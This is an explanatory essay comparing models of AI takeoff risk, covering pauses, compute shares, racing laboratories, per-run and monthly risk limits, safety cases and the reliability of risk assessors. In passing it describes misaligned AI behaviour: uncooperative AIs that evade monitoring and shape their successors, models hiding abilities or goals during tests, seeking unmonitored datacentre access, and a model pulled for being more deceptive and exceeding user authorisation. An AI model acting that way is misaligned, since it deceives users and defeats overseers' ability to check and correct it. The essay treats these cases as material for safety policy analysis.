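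At the start of takeoff, a month's pause with the usual safety research reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. The reduction shrinks as capability rises, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. According to Gan's formulas, about two-thirds of the danger is still ahead at that point. A month of learning would remove about 0.08 of the hazard, but a month of standing still would add about as much because the current model is already dangerous. A pause that moves research compute to safety helps until month 16.7, while one that gives all the compute to customers helps only until month 14.8.

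Many people would put the starting risk far below 75%. Gan cites forecasters at Samotsvety who gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. In the companion paper, Gan also uses a starting risk of 25% and lowers the 40% target to 10%, so the policy still removes the same proportion of the hazard. The table extends that scaling to lower starting risks. The 10% and 5% rows and the last column, which shows a 12-month pause beginning in month 17, are illustrative calculations using Gan's equations.

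| Risk at full speed | Pause at the start, usual safety research | Pause at the start, research compute moved to safety | Pause from month 17, usual safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 8% |

If the starting risk is lower, each pause changes the risk by a smaller absolute amount, but pausing stops helping in the same month. All the hazards shrink in the same proportion, so the benefit and harm of waiting still balance at that point. The timing depends much more on how steeply danger rises with capability and how much safety research achieves, and the estimates of both are also guesses.

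The risk from a long stall also depends on when it happens. Suppose progress stops for two years while laboratories do forty more runs without advancing the frontier. Those runs add no step hazard, but the models already in use still add state hazard. With the usual safety research and a starting risk of 75%, the chance of catastrophe during the two years is about 2% if the stall happens at the Automated Coder, 42% if it happens halfway through the capability range, and over 99% if it happens just before the end. With a starting risk of 25%, the three figures are about 0.5%, 11% and 72%.

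The highest of these figures may be too high. They depend on the assumption that a year without a catastrophe makes a model no less likely to cause one the next month, except through what safety researchers have learned. If the "settled once" view described earlier is right, using the same system for longer adds little risk, and a quiet year is some evidence that the system is safe, unless it was waiting for a better opportunity. But more permissions and hardware can make even a system with fixed goals more dangerous, so some state hazard probably remains.

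### If safety research achieves very little

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so Gan also tests the case in which it removes none. A rule that reserves 25% of compute for safety and leaves 7.7% for capability research lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30. If the safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 80%. A lag on research models raises it to about 92%, because most of the time it adds comes late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

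A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to about 70% even when nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory moves through the dangerous levels more quickly afterwards. Waiting adds only 0.028 of state hazard because the first model is fairly safe, while the faster climb avoids 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

Here the overhang of unused chips makes a pause safer, contrary to the usual worry, because Gan makes step hazard proportional to speed. A given advance therefore adds the same danger whether it takes a month or a year. Gan notes, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that catching up quickly could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. If the step term were $k(F)\,\dot F^2$, for example, covering the same range twice as fast would double the step hazard, and slower progress would reduce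 it even if nobody learned anything.

There are good reasons to think fast steps are more dangerous. In the earlier example of a two-year pause, developers lost the chance to examine thirty-nine intermediate models. Gan's main example includes no added risk from that loss. So anyone who expects to learn mainly by examining models slightly weaker than the dangerous ones has much less reason to trust the result about early pauses.

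Gan varies the other safety assumptions too. The table shows how many percentage points each policy takes off a 75% risk when its settings delay progress by up to a year. A negative number means the policy makes catastrophe more likely.

| Change to the main example | Minimum compute shares | Pause, research compute moved to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Lag on research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
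| None | 59 | 55 | 12 | 7 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 15 | 21 | 6 | −12 |
| Half of safety knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 47 | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff | 63 | 55 | 13 | 19 |
| State hazard continues after takeoff | 64 | 56 | 12 | 30 |

A policy that puts more compute into safety research from early on helps in every row. The lag helps a lot only if late research is especially productive or the danger continues after takeoff, because otherwise the knowledge comes too late to reduce the risk much.

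Gan disagrees with the AI Futures Project about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather add time late in takeoff. Gan agrees that the end of takeoff is the most dangerous period, and would therefore have laboratories wait before they reach it. Both positions are reasonable, but they rest on different beliefs about whether research on weaker models can protect people from stronger ones.

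### Learning early or learning late

Bostrom returned to the question in his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. As Gan describes it, Bostrom weighs the safety gained from delay against the exposure it adds, the same comparison as in $v = mA - w$. But Bostrom's version has several phases, and a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. He also lists a compute overhang as one way a pause could backfire.

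In the main example, Gan assumes that researchers learn no faster with better models and that everything they learn from weak models protects people equally well from strong ones. These assumptions leave out both of the main reasons to wait. Gan then relaxes them and looks for the best month to begin a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety.

- If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, pausing immediately is still best.
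- If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best start is month 2.1, though waiting until then improves the outcome by only 0.03 percentage points.
- If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of the 30% from pausing immediately.

Even in the last case, the pause begins almost six months before the frontier is halfway. Waiting matters more in a slower takeoff. If takeoff lasts 36 months and both assumptions hold, the best time to start the pause is around month 26, and waiting until then gains about six points. So Bostrom's argument can change the best date considerably, but in these examples most of the benefit comes from pausing at some point before the most dangerous stretch.

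The comparison assumes that a laboratory knows where it is in takeoff. A developer who waits for the ideal month might find that it has already passed. Waiting until month 9.2 lowers the risk by three points in the most favourable 18-month case, while in the main example a pause that begins in month 17 raises it by 15 points. Uncertainty about the date is a fairly strong reason to pause too early rather than too late.

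### Why competing laboratories would still go faster

In the companion paper, Gan examines why laboratories might race even if early delay would greatly reduce their own risk of destruction. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and the first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize.

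In Gan's model, the three racing laboratories finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083. The laboratories hurry partly because they are impatient and partly because each counts only its share of the danger it causes. But these two reasons alone would make a laboratory turn down an extra month only if it lowered cumulative hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the haste to competition for the prize.

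Gan partly determines the size of this last effect by setting the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. The 69-month figure also leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone outside the companies loses in a catastrophe. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, finishing in 69 months means spending only about 0.06% of compute on capability research, which still produces progress because total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. Probably no one would build so many chips under such a rule.

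If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety but could otherwise race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026. Its audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work, but they would not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed and each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

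### A model in which speed makes no difference

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, reaches a very different conclusion about speed. Its 2026 model divides the work of AI systems that help build the next generation of AI into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce successors that do the same kind of work.

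People and cooperative AIs create some uncooperative AIs by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and estimates at about 6% of their work. These uncooperative AIs can then spread themselves, for example by influencing how their successors are trained. People and cooperative AIs build monitoring tools and fix the problems they find, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to avoid detection.

Let $A$ be the total amount of AI work that goes into building AI, and $q$ the share of it that is uncooperative. In a simplified version without the replacement of old systems, $N$ is the rate at which new AI work appears, $N_u$ is the uncooperative part of it, and $\Lambda$ is the overall speed of development. Then

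$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \Lambda\,(N_u - qN), \qquad \frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \Lambda N$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\frac{dq}{d\ln A} = \frac{N_u}{N} - q$$

The speed $\Lambda$ cancels out, so fast and slow takeoffs go through the same shares at the same levels of automation, and only the dates differ. Halving the speed of everything would delay a loss of control but not make it less likely.

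In the central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at about 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high-risk. It crosses 10% when AI does about ten times as much development work as people, roughly 1.4 years after the two do equal amounts. The estimate is very uncertain, and when EleutherAI sampled its uncertain inputs many times, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the resulting futures.

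The central estimate may well be too pessimistic, because it assumes all the misbehaviour seen today can spread by itself. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction to the model, says that uncooperative models and traits can't currently survive without human help, but predicts that this will change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads by itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model is also unreliable once that share becomes large, because it leaves out open conflict between the two sides and policy changes made in response to what people observe.

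### Does safety work keep pace with time or with progress?

The two models disagree mainly about what slows down. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows every month even if capability stands still. EleutherAI measures monitoring, fixing and evasion against the growth of AI work, so a general slowdown affects them all equally. Under that assumption, $S$ in Gan's equation would depend on the level of capability reached, not on the date. An extra month at the same level would then add no safety knowledge, and slower progress at every level would only add state hazard.

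A slowdown can still help in EleutherAI's model if safety work doesn't slow down too. EleutherAI calculates that about tripling investment in monitoring, relative to total investment in AI development, would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. If AI progress slowed to a third of its current speed and people kept building monitoring tools at the same monthly pace, the effect should be much the same, because they would do three times as much monitoring work for each doubling of AI work.

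EleutherAI uses similar reasoning to test *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers discover that their AI is misaligned and slow down to fix it. They reduce the speed of progress roughly tenfold and increase safety investment by what EleutherAI guesses is another factor of ten. If returns to investment follow a square root, the second change makes safety work about three times as productive. Together they provide about

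$$10 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 32$$

times as much monitoring and fixing for each step of AI progress. EleutherAI puts the leakage in that scenario at 90%, and finds that a 30-fold increase would hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. It warns that the match depends on very rough readings of a fictional story, and that a leakage of 80% or 99% would give a sharply different answer.

The two models therefore agree more than they seem to. A governance slowdown that moves compute and researchers from capabilities to safety should lower the risk in both. An AI winter might not, because a company that is short of money could cut its safety team along with its training budget while customers keep using its existing models. If the winter is only a shortage of new chips, the outlook is considerably better, because safety researchers can continue with the hardware they have.

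Existing evidence doesn't yet show whether safety improves with research time or with the training of new models. EleutherAI used five recent reports in which Anthropic tested successive models for misbehaviour to estimate that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. But Anthropic released new and more capable models over the same period, so the decline could have come from months of research or from the opportunity to train a better-behaved successor. If a laboratory kept training twenty models a year while capability stalled, its results would help separate these explanations. If misbehaviour kept falling, safety work could progress without more capable models, and the repeated training runs might themselves be making the models safer.

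## Setting a limit on the risk of each run or each month

Rules about compute or speed change the risk by an amount nobody knows in advance. A government could instead decide how much total risk it will tolerate and require companies to stay below that level. It would have to turn that total into limits for the next training run or month, and someone would have to judge whether each company had stayed within them.

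### From a total target to a limit per run

Suppose a government accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe over forty training runs. If every run has the same limit $p$, the chance of getting through all forty must be 90%, so

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.9, \qquad p = 1 - 0.9^{1/40} \approx 0.26\%$$

By the 3/n bound, a safe record would have to include over 1,100 comparable runs to show that runs meet this limit. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

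| Total risk accepted over 40 runs | Limit per run | Safe runs needed to demonstrate it | Years at twenty runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025% | 11,900 | 600 |
| 10% | 0.26% | 1,140 | 57 |
| 25% | 0.72% | 420 | 21 |
| 40% | 1.3% | 235 | 12 |

Even the weakest target needs a record about six times as long as the forty runs it covers. The runs also have to be comparable, and successive models often aren't, so good behaviour by one model can be a poor guide to the next. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

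A limit per run must therefore rest on evidence about the particular model. Such evidence can support a small figure because the chance of a takeover is the product of four factors. If these were 5% for yield, 10% for goals, 50% for attempt and 80% for success, the product would be 0.2%, which meets the limit even though none of the four is below 5%. Developers can test one model's abilities and behaviour thousands of times without training another. But one mistake can make several figures wrong, since a model that hides its abilities during tests could hide its goals too.

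If the 10% target covered yield alone, it would work much like a speed limit. In the running example, the frontier could advance only 0.4 orders of magnitude in two years, about a sixth of full speed.

### One percent per company per month

The AI Futures Project proposes a monthly limit on existential risk, such as 1% per company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The regulator would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because measuring it afterwards is useless if a single failure is irreversible.

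The 1% comes from the example described earlier, in which the regime cuts the total risk of an 18-month takeoff from 75% to about 40%. The group doesn't show its calculation, but three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and the average limit is

$$1 - 0.6^{1/54} \approx 0.94\%$$

At full speed, the average monthly risk would be 2.5%. If the rules stretched takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to fall to just under 0.6% to keep the total risk the same. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum above the average because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

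The group chose the 40% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. If China sped up, the group would consider relaxing the limit. The 1% is therefore a guess about what is feasible, and is little guide to how much risk people ought to accept.

The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk per month is "enormously high" by the standards of aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, a 1% risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. A failure could also permanently disempower humanity rather than destroy one aircraft.

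Companies might struggle to meet even this limit when AI is changing quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need plans for catching a model that seeks unmonitored access to a datacentre, and internal rules that convince assessors they would follow those plans.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline

A government worried about a rival would want to limit delay as well as risk. Gan tests whether such a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. The 12-month limit applies at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them. The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

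The answer depends on how productive safety research is. Gan measures this productivity relative to the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. At that value, a month of the usual research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

The last model of takeoff is the hardest to bring under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, merely having it in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. If they had all of a laboratory's compute, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months altogether. If research is $a$ times as productive, it takes $17.2/a$ months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for takeoff and 12 for the delay, so

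$$\frac{17.2}{a} \le 30, \qquad a \ge 0.57$$

No policy can keep both promises below 0.57, because the calculation already gives safety research all the compute for the full 30 months, and a real laboratory would need some of that compute to develop the models.

Gan constructs a policy that does this and keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original full-speed schedule a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research uses only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The threshold is 0.69 rather than 0.57 mainly because advancing to the last model adds as much hazard as using it, so researchers need one more halving. Nobody has shown whether any policy works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

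At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the fitted full-speed case, but customers would receive nothing for two and a half years. A company without customers could hardly pay for the fast-growing compute that the policy depends on, though Gan's model assumes the compute keeps growing anyway. At the fitted productivity, a version that withholds less from customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services, and the risk is also 8%.

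The two thresholds depend on the starting assumptions. With a ceiling of exactly 1% per company, Gan's formulas give thresholds of about 0.64 and 0.76. If full-speed takeoff carried a 25% risk and the ceiling stayed at 1.6% per company, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.35. If half of what researchers learn from early models became useless by the end of takeoff, the constructed policy would need productivity above the fitted value.

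### Why nobody can measure the productivity of safety research

A month of the usual research removes 4.8% of later hazard at 0.57 of the fitted value, and 5.8% at 0.69. A government would have to distinguish between figures this close before it made its promises, and nobody knows how to do that.

Researchers can't directly measure whether the hazard is falling, because the catastrophe has never happened. They can count how often models lie or break rules in tests, but halving those counts needn't halve the chance of a takeover. A method might stop careless rule-breaking but do nothing about a model that waits for a good opportunity. Researchers also need to know how well today's methods will work on much stronger models, which don't exist yet. Gan notes Amodei's argument that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but treats it as a reason for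 optimism, not as a number regulators could use.

If research turns out less productive than expected, a ceiling on risk delays development further. In Gan's example, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed compute shares, less productive research raises the risk but doesn't change when capabilities arrive. A government that fears a rival more than an accident may prefer fixed shares because it can predict the delay.

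### A safety case before each run

A developer could also argue that a run is safe without putting a number on the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

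The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. For example, developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating and check whether the model recognises when it is being tested. They would not base training scores on the model's written reasoning, since rewarding particular reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. Versions of the model saved during training would attack the company's defences to find gaps, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

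Another staff member would write a dissenting report with a separate risk estimate, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, training would pause automatically. A new flaw that undermined the case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. These details appear in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

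Vetoes help most when the reviewers have different evidence. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 87.5%. If all three relied on the same misleading test, that chance could stay close to 50%. The reviewers also work for the company whose run they would stop, although OpenAI would give auditors access to check the case.

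OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in this way in August 2026, while it did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and test its safeguards. A review can therefore increase the number of runs while delaying the most dangerous one. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that this slows releases. Mowshowitz doubts that the September guidelines would be enough, but considers them far better than current practice if OpenAI really follows them.

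A safety case still contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody writes it down. Reviewers who approve twenty runs a year, each with a 1% risk they consider negligible, accept about an 18% chance of catastrophe each year. Asking them to state the acceptable risk as a number would at least make that yearly total visible.

### What each kind of limit encourages

A limit per run gives companies a reason to change what they count as a run. If the target for total risk is fixed at 10%, a company that plans ten runs instead of forty can take a 1% risk on each instead of 0.26%. It can then train fewer, larger models, which gives researchers thirty fewer chances to examine a model between runs. Having to prepare a safety case for every run also encourages companies to plan fewer runs.

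The incentive reverses if the government fixes the limit at 0.26% per run and lets companies do as many runs as they like. A company could split a run with a 1% risk into four stages that each pass, and the total risk would hardly change. The split could still be useful, because each stage gives people another chance to stop. But after 200 runs at the limit, the total risk would be 41%.

A monthly limit avoids arguments over what counts as a run, but companies can meet it by spreading the same risk over more time. Suppose an advance in capability adds a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A company that makes the advance in three months adds 0.04 a month and exceeds a 1% monthly limit. If it takes a year, it stays within the limit, but the advance still carries an 11% risk. Using existing models during the extra nine months adds further risk, unless safety research offsets it.

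A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If three companies each took a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe could reach 42% in 18 months and 84% in five years. Gan's ceiling and deadline together would permit a 77% risk over 30 months, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The risk in the constructed policy is much lower, though, because most months are well below the ceiling.

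Gan mentions a budget for cumulative hazard as an alternative. A 10% limit on total risk allows a cumulative hazard of 0.105, which three companies at the 1% monthly ceiling would use up in three and a half months. They would then have to stop training new models and stop using their most dangerous existing ones.

In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company couldn't avoid such a review by splitting a run or waiting a few months. But the reviews would need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI's preferred starting point is perplexity, which is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves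 open who would enforce the limits.

### Can anyone trust the assessors' numbers?

Any limit on risk depends on someone's estimate of the risk, and experts could reasonably differ by a factor of ten or more. Even an average of their estimates can depend heavily on one assessor. If three equally weighted assessors estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is 1.2%, so the company fails a 1% limit even though two of the three put the risk below it. Replacing the third assessor could reverse the decision.

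Experience would do little to show who was right. If three companies each carried a 1% risk every month, they would have a 70% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. At 3% each, the chance would still be 33%, so a year without one would be only about twice as likely at the lower risk.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection. It expects companies to press assessors for favourable results, and it warns that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Such bias would be harder to prove than a false report of compute use. Assessors who focus on the coming months may also give companies little reason to do safety research that takes years to produce results.

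The group still considers a well-run limit on risk the best of its proposals, because compute and speed are only rough proxies for danger. A company can lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a misbehaving model or by choosing a safer method that is ten times less efficient, but neither step counts under a compute rule. The group would begin with simpler rules while assessors gained experience. METR already examines companies from the inside, but the risk report that the AI Futures Project cites as an example gives no numerical estimate, so even existing assessors would have to start estimating risk numerically, as such a limit requires.
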